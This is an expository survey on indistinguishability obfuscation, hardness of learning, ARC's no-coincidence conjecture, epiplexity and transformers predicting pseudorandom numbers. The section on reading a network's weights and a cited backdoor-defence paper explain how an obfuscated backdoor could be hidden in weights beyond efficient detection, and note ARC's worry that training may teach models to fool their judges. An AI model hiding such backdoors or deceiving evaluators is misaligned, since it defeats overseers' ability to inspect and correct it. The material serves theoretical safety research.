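### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal. An efficient procedure iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it preserves behaviour and if, for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of equal size that agree on every input, every efficient distinguisher D satisfies

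|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negligible.

For example, one program might compute *x*² − 1 directly and another multiply *x* − 1 by *x* + 1. If both are padded to the same length and obfuscated, no efficient reader can tell which formula the programmer used. The guarantee does not cover two programs that differ on even one input. The impossibility proof does not rule out iO, because iO only has to hide differences between programs with identical behaviour, and every program that behaves like the merged one leaks the same secret.

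An inefficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists. Given a circuit, the obfuscator searches all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one with the same behaviour, so two equivalent circuits of equal size yield the same obfuscated circuit. If P equaled NP, this search would be efficient, so iO could exist in a world without any other cryptography. Canetti et al. (2025) point out that iO alone therefore implies no computational hardness, but that together with the assumption P ≠ NP it gives public-key encryption.

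Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that iO is the best possible obfuscation, even though it is only guaranteed to hide which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. Suppose some other obfuscator B, perhaps one that nobody has discovered, hides a secret in the program C. If C is padded to the length of B(C), the two programs have the same size and behaviour, so iO(C) is indistinguishable from iO(B(C)). Anyone who has B(C) could run iO on it, so iO(B(C)) reveals nothing that B(C) didn't. Applying iO to the padded C therefore hides whatever B would have hidden, without the programmer needing to know B.

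### A construction, but not yet a usable one

The first candidate obfuscator for general programs appeared in 2013 and relied on a new algebraic object called a multilinear map. Other researchers later broke the assumption behind it. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction from four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. The first two are that learning with errors is hard, and that a version of learning parity with noise that uses arithmetic modulo a large prime is hard. The third is that there is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits, and the fourth is a Diffie–Hellman assumption about certain elliptic curves.

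The security proof needs strong forms of these assumptions because it goes through the program's inputs one at a time. With *k* input bits that takes about 2ᵏ steps, so an attacker's advantage could be negligible at each step but large in total. Jain, Lin and Sahai therefore assume that the problems resist attackers whose running time is 2^(*n*ᶜ) for some constant *c* > 0, and they choose the security parameter *n* large enough to cover all the steps. A large quantum computer would also break the elliptic-curve assumption. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum attack, including one that relies on a new variant of learning with errors.

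Obfuscation takes a lot of time and storage. In a 2017 experiment with an older type of construction, obfuscating a program that outputs the AND of 32 bits took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of code. The corresponding estimate for the AES cipher was 18 million gigabytes of code, which would take 272 years to run once.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, speed up one of the most time-consuming steps in constructing iO. Recent schemes start from functional encryption, in which a key for a function *f* lets its holder compute *f*(*m*) from an encryption of *m* and learn nothing else. Converting this into iO used to require a nested encryption for every input bit. Suegami and colleagues replace the nesting with matrix products. They estimate that this step becomes at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time. Even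 if the step took only a nanosecond, the total would be more than 3 × 10¹⁶ years. The scheme also depends on a new lattice assumption, and its proof for general circuits is in an idealised model.

Engineers who need iO still leave it out of their implementations. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed quantum circuits for a signature scheme whose security depends on iO. The best reported overhead grows only slightly faster than the size of the original circuit, but they found even that too large, so they implemented the scheme without obfuscation and marked where it would have to go. In the *Machina iO* roadmap, PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, set a target of the third quarter of 2026 for obfuscating a program with at least 64 input bits. This would be the first obfuscation of a program with too many possible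 inputs for a lookup table to work.

### Removing a key at one point

In most proofs that use iO, the programmer first rewrites a program to remove some secret without changing the program's behaviour. The standard tool for this is a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of a key K can pick an input *x** and compute a punctured key that gives the correct value F_K(*x*) for every other input *x*. The missing value F_K(*x**) is computationally indistinguishable from a random string to someone who holds only the punctured key.

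The tree construction from the previous section already has this property. Take the same toy generator and the key 10, and puncture at the input 011, whose value is 01. The path to that leaf passes through the labels 10, 01 and 00. The punctured key leaves these out and lists the labels of the nodes that branch off the path:

| Node | Label | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
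| 00 | 11 | 000, 001 |
| 010 | 10 | 010 |

These three labels are enough to compute every value except the one at 011. For 128-bit inputs and labels, the punctured key holds 128 labels, or 2,048 bytes. The missing value looks random to someone with the punctured key because they never see the label at the top. Its two children therefore look like independent random strings, and publishing one doesn't help predict the other. Repeating this argument at each level shows that the advantage in distinguishing the missing value from random is at most 128 times the best advantage against the generator.

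Now suppose an owner wants to publish code for the function. Pick *x** at random and consider three programs, padded to equal length:

- The original program contains K and outputs F_K(*x*) on every input.
- The punctured program contains the punctured key and the stored value *y* = F_K(*x**). It outputs *y* on *x** and uses the punctured key everywhere else.
- The altered program is the same as the punctured one except that it stores a random string *r* in place of *y*.

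The original and punctured programs agree on every input, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable. The punctured and altered programs almost always disagree at *x**, so iO's guarantee doesn't cover them. But they use the same punctured key and differ only in one string, which is F_K(*x**) in the punctured program and random in the altered one. If a tester could tell their obfuscated versions apart, someone with the punctured key and a string of unknown type could build the program with that string, obfuscate it and use the tester to learn whether the string was F_K(*x**) or random. That would break the punctured function's security. If efficient testers have an advantage of at most 2⁻⁸⁰ in each of the two steps, they can tell the obfuscated original from the obfuscated altered program with an advantage of at most 2⁻⁷⁹, even if they have the code and know *x**.

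The tester can run the code on *x** and read the answer, but it can't tell whether that answer is the function's real output or a random string that somebody put there. The proof needs both steps because the original program's code contains the key K, and it can't use the function's security until the iO step has replaced that program with one that never contained the whole key. A tester that also had an unmodified copy of the same program could still compare the two answers.

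*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses this chain with a one-bit output that the altered program reverses at *x**. A tester that could distinguish the true bit from its opposite with advantage δ could distinguish it from a random bit with advantage δ/2, so the reversal is hidden as well. The paper applies this result to defences that inspect a model's inputs while it runs.

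### What this means for reading a network's weights

A neural network can implement any circuit. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 1.5 computes AND, and similar units compute OR and NOT. Anyone could therefore write an obfuscated circuit into a network's weights, one unit per gate.

If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient method can correctly report, for every network and every input, whether the network handles that input as an exception to its general rule. Such a method would give different answers for the original and altered programs, and so would tell them apart. Under the same assumptions, no efficient method can completely explain every circuit.

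The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical work on making AI systems safe. Its post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concludes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The post describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as hiding everything except input–output behaviour, but that is the stronger virtual black-box property, which Barak and colleagues ruled out. The conclusion needs only iO's weaker guarantee, because two networks can behave identically for different reasons and iO would hide which reason applies.

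None of this shows that training produces unreadable networks. By the theorem, every efficient method fails on some circuits, but the circuits in the proof come from somebody deliberately running an obfuscator. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in small steps to reduce errors on data, and no known result shows that this produces anything like an obfuscated program. The known constructions are also far too large to appear without being noticed. The obfuscated AND of 32 bits takes as much storage as a model with about 5.8 billion two-byte weights.

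There is also no proof that trained networks can't hide how they work. A network could be hard to read without meeting the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and hiding one fact may be much easier than hiding every difference between equivalent programs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries in particular that training optimises a model to look good to the people who judge it, and perhaps to fool them. Deliberate tampering is a separate case, because an attacker can choose the worst circuit. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* grants that a single pathological pair of indistinguishable mechanisms might interest only theorists, and would leave open how often failures occur and whether a method can fail gracefully.

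### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's argument that trained networks have explanations starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which says that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Nobody has proved this, but they see no reason for a deviation. If 11% of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find a reason.

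Eric Neyman set out a formal version for circuits in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so that the whole circuit only permutes the possible strings. The strings have 3*n* bits. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

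- for every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P is an outrageous coincidence because 2²ⁿ inputs end in *n* zeros. If C were a truly random permutation, each of them would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends the same way. The chance that none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

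At *n* = 10, about 1,024 of the million or so relevant inputs should violate P, and the chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have P anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns a string ending in zeros into one ending in ones, and the advice could just be this fact.

Neyman's first attempt used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was too easy, since a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always saw 1. Sampling doesn't help with P, because a random circuit violates it on only one relevant input in 2ⁿ. At *n* = 128, a verifier would practically never find a violation by trying inputs.

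The advice doesn't have to be a proof. A circuit might leave the first *n* bits unchanged and scramble the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, and the chance that none of them violates P is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P, and because the unchanged bits may be its only evidence, it will probably also accept many that don't have P.

### Reasons for and against

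The main argument for the conjecture is that there are too few circuits for P to occur by chance. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from *n*² layers, each feeding the 3*n* wires in random order into *n* gates chosen from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For *n* = 20 there are fewer than 2²³²'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, and each has P by chance with probability about 2⁻¹'⁵¹²'⁰⁰⁰. The expected number of circuits that have P by chance is therefore below 2⁻¹'²⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰. This estimate treats circuits as random permutations, so a circuit that has P must differ from a random permutation. According to the conjecture, a short piece of advice can always reveal the difference.

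There is also some small-scale evidence. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure of the circuits with P made it obvious at a glance why they had it. A comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes a related principle about graphs with far too many triangles, which does hold. But ARC considered the graph setting too simple to be informative, and small circuits may be easier to explain than large ones.

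On the other side, the conjecture resembles a statement that most complexity theorists reject. A problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a short certificate that an efficient procedure can check, and in coNP if every "no" instance has one. A circuit without P has an easy certificate, namely an input that violates it. Certifying P itself means ruling out 2²ⁿ inputs. Neyman shows that this is as hard as any problem in coNP by turning an arbitrary circuit C into the reversible circuit

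C′(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x*, *y*, *z*) if C(*x*) = 1, and (*x*, *y*, *z* with every bit flipped) if C(*x*) = 0.

C′ has P exactly when C never outputs 1 (the post's footnote mistakenly says the reverse). So if V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC also believes that NP and coNP differ, so its conjecture relies on V having to reject only 99% of those circuits. V can then accept any circuit with a suspicious irregularity, such as an unusual mix of gate types, without determining whether it has P. According to Neyman, many theoretical computer scientists still think the conjecture is false.

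An obfuscated circuit is not automatically a counterexample to the conjecture, even if the original circuit had an obvious reason for P that the obfuscator hid. The conjecture requires only that good advice exist, not that anyone can find it from the circuit. The advice could consist of the original circuit, its explanation and the random bits that the obfuscator used. A verifier that knows the obfuscator could run it again and check that the result matches. Because the conjecture doesn't require that anyone can find the advice, even a proof of it wouldn't give an auditor a way to explain a finished network.

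Work on obfuscation also uses random reversible circuits. Canetti and colleagues try to build iO by making many small random changes to a reversible circuit that each preserve the circuit's behaviour. Their security argument builds on another conjecture by Gowers, about how random these circuits look. The assumption that random reversible circuits look like random permutations supports both this possible way to hide structure and ARC's estimate of how unlikely P is.

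Progress since 2025 has been limited. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100% for circuits that lack P. The assumption is roughly that certain translations between problems don't send nearly every random circuit to one with suspicious structure. One of the conjecture's proponents replied that it wasn't clear why this should hold. The verifier's running time may also grow exponentially as the remaining error shrinks, so the result doesn't lead to NP = coNP. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture false, but notes that a disproof would establish NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, which nobody expects soon. Even if the conjecture is true, ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out a circuit that has P by sheer luck.

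The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said in 2025 that it hadn't worked on the conjecture directly for some time, though its wider research programme partly depends on the belief behind it. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random network, and ARC treats this as a coincidence that needs explaining. A human need not be able to follow the explanation, as long as a program can use it to estimate, for example, how often the network will fail badly. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's turn to a more concrete goal, which is to predict a network's outputs from its weights better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC has an algorithm that does this for the average output of a simple type of network, but its accuracy is an average over random weights rather than trained ones.

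For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. This record would serve as the advice, much as the random bits do in the obfuscation example. According to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and a continued failure to find good small examples would be a serious warning sign.

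## What can no efficient learner extract from data?

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn efficiently to predict a program's outputs from examples, without reading its code. The learner receives random inputs, each labelled with the value of an unknown function *f* from a known class, such as all neural networks of a certain size. It outputs a hypothesis, a program that predicts *f* on new inputs. The learner succeeds if, for every *f* in the class and every distribution of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Its running time must be polynomial in the input length *n*, 1/ε and 1/δ. Researchers call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

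### A learner as a distinguisher

If a class contains a pseudorandom function, no efficient learner can learn it. Suppose an efficient learner could produce a hypothesis that was right on three quarters of new inputs. Then we could use it to test whether an unknown function with one output bit is pseudorandom or truly random. We label random inputs with the function, run the learner on them, draw a fresh input, and output 1 if the hypothesis predicts the function's value there. The test outputs 1 with probability ¾ for the pseudorandom function. It does so with probability only ½ for a truly random function, because the value at a new input is independent of everything the learner saw. The test therefore has advantage ¼, but no efficient test can have that large an advantage against a pseudorandom function. With 100 fresh inputs and a threshold of 63 correct predictions, the advantage rises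 to about 0.99.

The same argument rules out a learner that is right 51% of the time. It also covers learners that choose their own inputs, because the tester of a pseudorandom function may query the function on inputs of its choice.

With a 128-bit key, 200 labelled examples almost always leave only one key that fits, since the expected number of wrong keys that agree with all 200 labels is about 2¹²⁸ · 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁷². A learner with unlimited time could try every key and then predict perfectly. An efficient learner can't do this search, and more data doesn't help because the examples it has are already enough to single out the key.

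### Whatever the representation

Some early hardness results concerned only the form of the learner's answer. One example involves formulas that are an OR of three terms, each an AND of inputs or their negations. Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that, under a standard assumption about NP-hard problems, no efficient learner for these formulas can always give its answer as a formula of the same kind. Valiant had already shown that the same functions can be learned efficiently if the learner writes its hypothesis as a different type of formula.

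A representation-independent hardness result holds whatever efficient program the learner outputs as its hypothesis. This is the relevant standard for neural networks, since a useful copy of a network needn't have the same weights or even be a network. Kearns and Valiant proved the first such results for simple classes in 1989. One class was small finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time with limited memory. They showed that learning these is at least as hard as breaking the RSA cryptosystem or solving Goldwasser and Micali's problem of recognising squares. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, note that all known results of this type assume either that some cryptographic problem is hard or that typical instances of some other problem are. Reductions from NP-hard problems are very difficult to use when the learner may answer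 in any form.

Hardness also depends on how the learner gets its data. In 1987, Dana Angluin gave an efficient algorithm that learns automata if it can choose inputs, see the answers, and have its guesses at the automaton checked. Small automata therefore can't compute pseudorandom functions, even though nobody knows how to learn these automata efficiently from random examples alone.

### Hard functions in small networks

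Daniely and Vardi extended these results to very small neural networks. They start from a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a constant number *k* of seed bits. A public random list gives the seed positions for each output bit, and a fixed rule P combines the bits at those positions. They assume that such generators can stretch *n* seed bits to *n*ˢ output bits for any constant *s*, and that no efficient tester has advantage above ⅓, which is a weaker requirement than the usual negligible advantage.

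Each output bit becomes one labelled example, whose input encodes the list of positions. Take the seed 10110, *k* = 3 and the positions (1, 4, 2). The input has three blocks of five bits, and a single 0 in each block marks a position:

01111 11101 10111.

The label is P(1, 1, 0), because the seed's first, fourth and second bits are 1, 1 and 0. A small formula can compute this label. The seed has zeros at positions 2 and 5, so the AND of a block's second and fifth bits is 1 exactly when the marked seed bit is 1. The AND of the other three bits is 1 exactly when the marked seed bit is 0. An OR of at most 2ᵏ combinations of such checks gives the label. The seed determines which bits go into each AND, and the learner would have to work out that choice from examples.

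A learner for these formulas can be used as a distinguisher by training it on part of a string that is either the generator's output or random, and testing it on the rest. It will be nearly always right on the generator's output but wrong about half the time on a random string. A network with one hidden layer can compute the formulas, so such networks are also hard to learn, provided the number of hidden units grows with *n*, however slowly. Under a stronger assumption, Daniely and Vardi prove that learning networks with a fixed number *k* of hidden units takes time at least proportional to *n*^(β*k*). One conjecture about a specific generator allows β = 1/21, so with 210 hidden units the exponent would be 10.

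Every block of the inputs in this proof contains exactly one zero, and learning may be easy on more natural inputs. Much of the later work therefore uses Gaussian inputs, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve. The signs of the coordinates are uniformly random bits, to which a network can apply a hard function. A network with moderate weights can't compute a sign exactly, because its output changes gradually as a coordinate crosses zero. Daniely and Vardi add a component that pushes the output to zero whenever a coordinate is too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. Anyone with examples of the hard function can turn them into Gaussian examples by giving each bit a random size and adjusting the label as this component would. A learner for the networks would therefore also learn the hard function.

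This construction needs three hidden layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to two by assuming instead that learning with rounding is hard. This problem is a relative of learning with errors that rounds each answer instead of adding a random error. In the earlier example with *q* = 97, where the exact answer was 33, a solver might learn only that the answer lies in the fourth tenth of the range. Rounding is not random, so the rounded answer is a fixed function of the coefficients, as noise-free learning requires. The result holds if no algorithm solves learning with rounding even in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves hardness for a single hidden layer on Gaussian inputs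 under standard cryptographic assumptions, but its proof needs a little Gaussian noise.

Chen and colleagues also prove, without any assumption, that no learner can efficiently learn every network with two hidden layers if it can only ask for averages over the data, to limited precision. This result covers noisy versions of gradient descent but not ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which looks at individual examples.

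An efficient algorithm can learn a network with one hidden layer if it can query the network. Above some constant depth, networks can compute pseudorandom functions, and Chen and colleagues show that even queries don't make such networks efficiently learnable if the learning with errors problem is hard.

These theorems are compatible with the success of deep learning. They show that every efficient learner fails on some networks in the class, but the networks in the proofs have a secret built into their weights, and text and photographs needn't come from such networks. However, in 2020 Daniely and Vardi proved, under an assumption about random logic formulas, that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even when their weights come from certain natural distributions. The inputs in that result can again be unnatural.

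### From hard learning problems to cryptography

Conversely, Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Kearns and Richard Lipton showed in 1993 that a learning problem that is hard on average can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. The seed describes a random function *f* from the class being learned and a list of *m* random inputs, and the generator outputs the inputs followed by *f*'s values on them. Suppose *f* takes 1,000 bits to describe and *m* = 2,000. The inputs appear in both the seed and the output, so the output is longer by 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits. The inputs are random, and predicting *f*'s value on an input from the earlier examples is exactly the learning problem. If no efficient learner can do this noticeably better than guessing, every bit of the output is unpredictable, and by Yao's theorem the whole output looks random.

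PAC hardness alone is not enough for this construction. It means only that every learner fails on some function, possibly a different one for each learner, whereas a generator needs a random function to be hard for all learners. Goldberg and colleagues describe a version of learning more closely linked to cryptography, in which the learner also receives the code of the program that produced its examples. If one-way functions didn't exist, a learner could run this program backwards to find random choices that would explain the examples, and use them to predict new labels.

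*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a watermark for generated text that is undetectable if no efficient learner can learn a certain class of randomised automata. That assumption depends in turn on the hardness of a version of learning parity with noise in which the secret has few ones.

### Recognising structure is enough to learn it

Results on natural properties show that producing a predictor can be closely related to recognising that data has some structure, though producing a predictor seems harder. A natural property is an efficient test on the full table of a function's values that accepts a sizeable share of random functions and rejects every function with a small circuit. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich introduced the idea in the 1990s and pointed out that such a test would break any sufficiently secure pseudorandom function,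 since pseudorandom functions have small circuits.

Goldberg and colleagues explain how to turn a test like this into a learner. The learner uses the unknown function *f* to build a pseudorandom generator whose outputs are tables of functions with small circuits whenever *f* has a small circuit. The test rejects these outputs but accepts many random strings, so it is a distinguisher for the generator. The generator's security proof is a reduction that converts any distinguisher into a program that computes *f* on most inputs. This reduction is normally used to show that a hard *f* gives a secure generator, but here the learner applies it to the test to get such a program.

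Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to measure an object's complexity. One of its main problems is to decide, given a string *x*, a time limit *t* and a size *s*, whether some program of at most *s* bits prints *x* within *t* steps. An efficient solution would break every pseudorandom generator. Suppose a generator stretches 128 bits to a million and its code takes 10,000 bits. A program of about 10,128 bits can then print any of its outputs quickly, but only a fraction of about 2⁻⁹⁸⁹⁸⁷² of million-bit strings have such a short program. The survey by Goldberg and colleagues gives settings in which solving such a problem is equivalent to efficient learning.

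### Epiplexity

A pseudorandom generator's output has a very short description that no efficient observer can find. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, although a model trained on it would learn nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a learner with limited computation can extract from data. The measure separates learnable structure from what only looks like noise to that learner.

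They use a two-part code, which first describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help. If the model gives an outcome probability *p*, encoding that outcome takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. For a random variable X and a time limit T, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The minimum is over programs that can both sample from their distribution and compute the probability of any given string within the time limit. The length |P*| is the epiplexity of X, the structure that a model has to store. The second term at P* is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that remains unpredictable.

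With a random seed, the output of the generator in the previous example has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy. A short program can sample from the right distribution by drawing a seed and running the generator, but the definition also requires it to compute the probability of a given string, and for that it would have to find out which seeds produce the string. Other efficient models can't do well either. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in 1,024 can have a probability above 2¹⁰ times the uniform value 2⁻ⁿ. If the model gave such high probabilities to the generator's outputs much more often, checking for them would efficiently distinguish those outputs from random strings. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an *n*-bit output and a best efficient advantage of ε, the time-bounded entropy is more than *n* − 2 − *n*ε, while the epiplexity is at most a constant plus *n*ε.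 For a million-bit output and a negligible ε, over 999,997 bits therefore appear to be noise, and an efficient learner can extract almost nothing.

High epiplexity is harder to prove. Finzi and colleagues show only that, if one-way functions exist, some distributions have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with the data's length. This is far below their estimates for real data, which they make with neural networks because nobody can search through all programs. Their quick method is to train a network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The idea is that a model must have absorbed a lot if its predictions kept improving for a long time, but this estimate isn't a rigorous bound. A slower method describes the trained network explicitly by encoding the training of a student model on a teacher's outputs. It usually gives a value several times smaller, although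 the two methods rank datasets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues first tested the measure on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned almost at once. On rule 30 the loss didn't improve, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 creates moving shapes that collide, and the models kept improving with more computation. The programs for the three rules are almost equally short and run for the same number of steps, so neither length nor running time explains the difference.

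They also found that the order of the data matters. With only eight steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict the final row from the initial one as well as is theoretically possible, but it did persistently worse in the reverse direction. Many people believe that rule 30 is one-way, though nobody has proved it. In a test on chess games, predicting the moves from the final position was harder than predicting the final position from the moves, and it gave higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned the harder order solved chess puzzles about as well as models that had learned the easier one, but they judged more accurately which side was ahead.

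In a comparison of text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers so well to other tasks. They warn that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model absorbs, and that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task.

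More computation can also reduce epiplexity. With a limited budget, a model of rule 54 has to learn many shapes and the results of their collisions. Above a certain budget, a model that works through the steps one by one suddenly does better, and the measured epiplexity drops because the rule is short.

### Transformers and weak generators

*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can with suitable weights simulate two common non-cryptographic generators, the linear congruential generator and the Mersenne Twister. The proof does not show whether training would find those weights.

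In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which follow the rule *x* → *ax* + *c* modulo *m*. Given the start of a sequence, the model had to predict the next number for values of *a* and *c* that never appeared in training. For *m* = 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough after training on 100,000 sequences. A two-layer model trained on 1,024 multipliers and 1,024 increments reached 100% accuracy for *m* = 2³². When the modulus was also new, the models needed at least three layers, and the largest test modulus was 2¹⁶.

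The models exploited a known weakness. If *m* is a power of 2 and the sequence visits every value, its lowest *k* bits repeat every 2ᵏ steps. For example, *x* → 5*x* + 3 modulo 16 gives

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, …

The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders modulo 4 repeat every four steps. The ninth number, 9 (1001 in binary), has the same last three bits as the number eight places earlier, 1 (0001). Tao and colleagues found that the model with *m* = 2,048 paid most attention to the number 2ᵏ places back, for the largest *k* available, and copied its lowest *k* bits. Weaker attention to other positions helped it work out the higher bits. When the researchers blocked all but the strongest connection, the model could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones.

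When the modulus *m* was unknown, one attention head picked out the largest number so far, which gives an estimate of *m*. Replacing that head's output with its output on a sequence with modulus 1,024 often made the model predict numbers below 1,024. Other heads handled remainders for particular primes, and removing the head for 7 left the model unable to predict the base-7 digits.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators, which hide the same kind of sequence by shifting, mixing, rotating and cutting off its bits. One of these is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The largest experiment used a modulus of *m* = 2²², a model with 52 million parameters and about 5.4 billion training tokens. With *m* = 2¹⁶, a model that saw only the top bit of each number in the otherwise unscrambled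 sequence still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy. From *m* = 2²⁰ upwards, training from scratch failed within the available budget, so they began with models or data from smaller moduli. The trained models grouped numbers whose binary digits have similar runs of zeros, a pattern that rotation leaves unchanged. Tao and Barkeshli can't yet fully explain how the models make their predictions.

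We can infer little about cryptographic generators from these successes. At *m* = 2²² there are only about four million hidden states, so exhaustive search would break even a well-designed generator of that size. The more relevant measure is how the difficulty of prediction grows with the state's length in bits, and the transformers did poorly on it. For permuted generators, they needed about ½√*m* outputs to reach 90% accuracy, a number that doubles with every two extra bits. That is 1,024 outputs at 22 bits, but the same formula would give about 9 × 10¹⁸ for the 128-bit state of NumPy's generator. A conventional attack published in 2020 needs only 64 outputs from a generator of that size, although it requires the multiplier and can take 20,000 hours of processor time.

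The same is true of the linear generators, where the number of examples grew roughly as the fourth root of *m*, doubling with every four extra bits. But when *m* is a known power of 2 and the sequence visits every value, three outputs are enough to solve for *a* and *c*, as in the earlier example with modulus 101. The transformers learned to predict these sequences without finding this efficient method.

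A cryptographic generator has no known weakness of this kind that training could exploit. Training a transformer is an efficient procedure, so if the model learned to predict a secure generator's output noticeably better than guessing, the training run would break the assumption that the generator's security rests on. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

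## Can a model imitate its source so well that no efficient test sees a difference?

Imitating a source can be much easier than predicting it. No efficient learner can predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, but anyone can imitate it by flipping coins. A model that outputs random bits therefore passes every efficient test, even if it has learned nothing about the generator's seed. For most other sources, a model has to learn something to pass, and how much depends on the tests.

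### Simulated outcomes

A predictor assigns each individual a probability, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. The patient either survives or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the event to check the probability. If records held only age and tumour size, one could count how many similar patients survived, but a record with a whole genome matches no other patient. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues proposed checking instead whether outcomes simulated from the predictions look like real ones.

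Let *r*(*x*) be the true probability that individual *x* has outcome 1, and *p*(*x*) the predicted one. A test A receives a randomly drawn individual and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of flipping a coin that lands on 1 with probability *p*(*x*). The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with error ε, if every A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(*x*, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(*x*, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

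Here ε is a fixed number such as 0.05, whereas cryptography demands a negligible advantage. Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits a survival predictor:

- No access: the board sees a patient's file and an outcome, and has to judge whether the outcome is real.
- Sample access: the board also sees the prediction for that patient.
- Oracle access: the board can ask for predictions on any other patients, including invented ones who differ from this patient in one detail.
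- Code access: the board has the predictor's full code.

### Groups and calibration

Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups with true rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictor predicts 0.5 for everyone. A test of the overall rate, which outputs the outcome itself, has advantage zero because real and simulated outcomes both equal 1 half the time. A second test outputs 1 only when the person is in the first group and the outcome is 1. This happens with probability ½ × 0.7 = 0.35 on real outcomes and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 on simulated ones, so the test's advantage is 0.10. Dividing by the group's share of the population, ½, gives 0.20, which is how far the predictor underestimates that group's rate.

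The same calculation works for any group and links the no-access level to an older fairness condition, multiaccuracy. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction is within α of the true rate for every group in a chosen collection, where groups may overlap. This holds if every test of the form "in this group and outcome 1" has advantage at most αγ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Conversely, Dwork and colleagues turn each no-access test into two groups: the individuals for whom the test outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, and those for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. If the average prediction is within ε/2 of the true rate on both groups, the test's advantage is at most ε.

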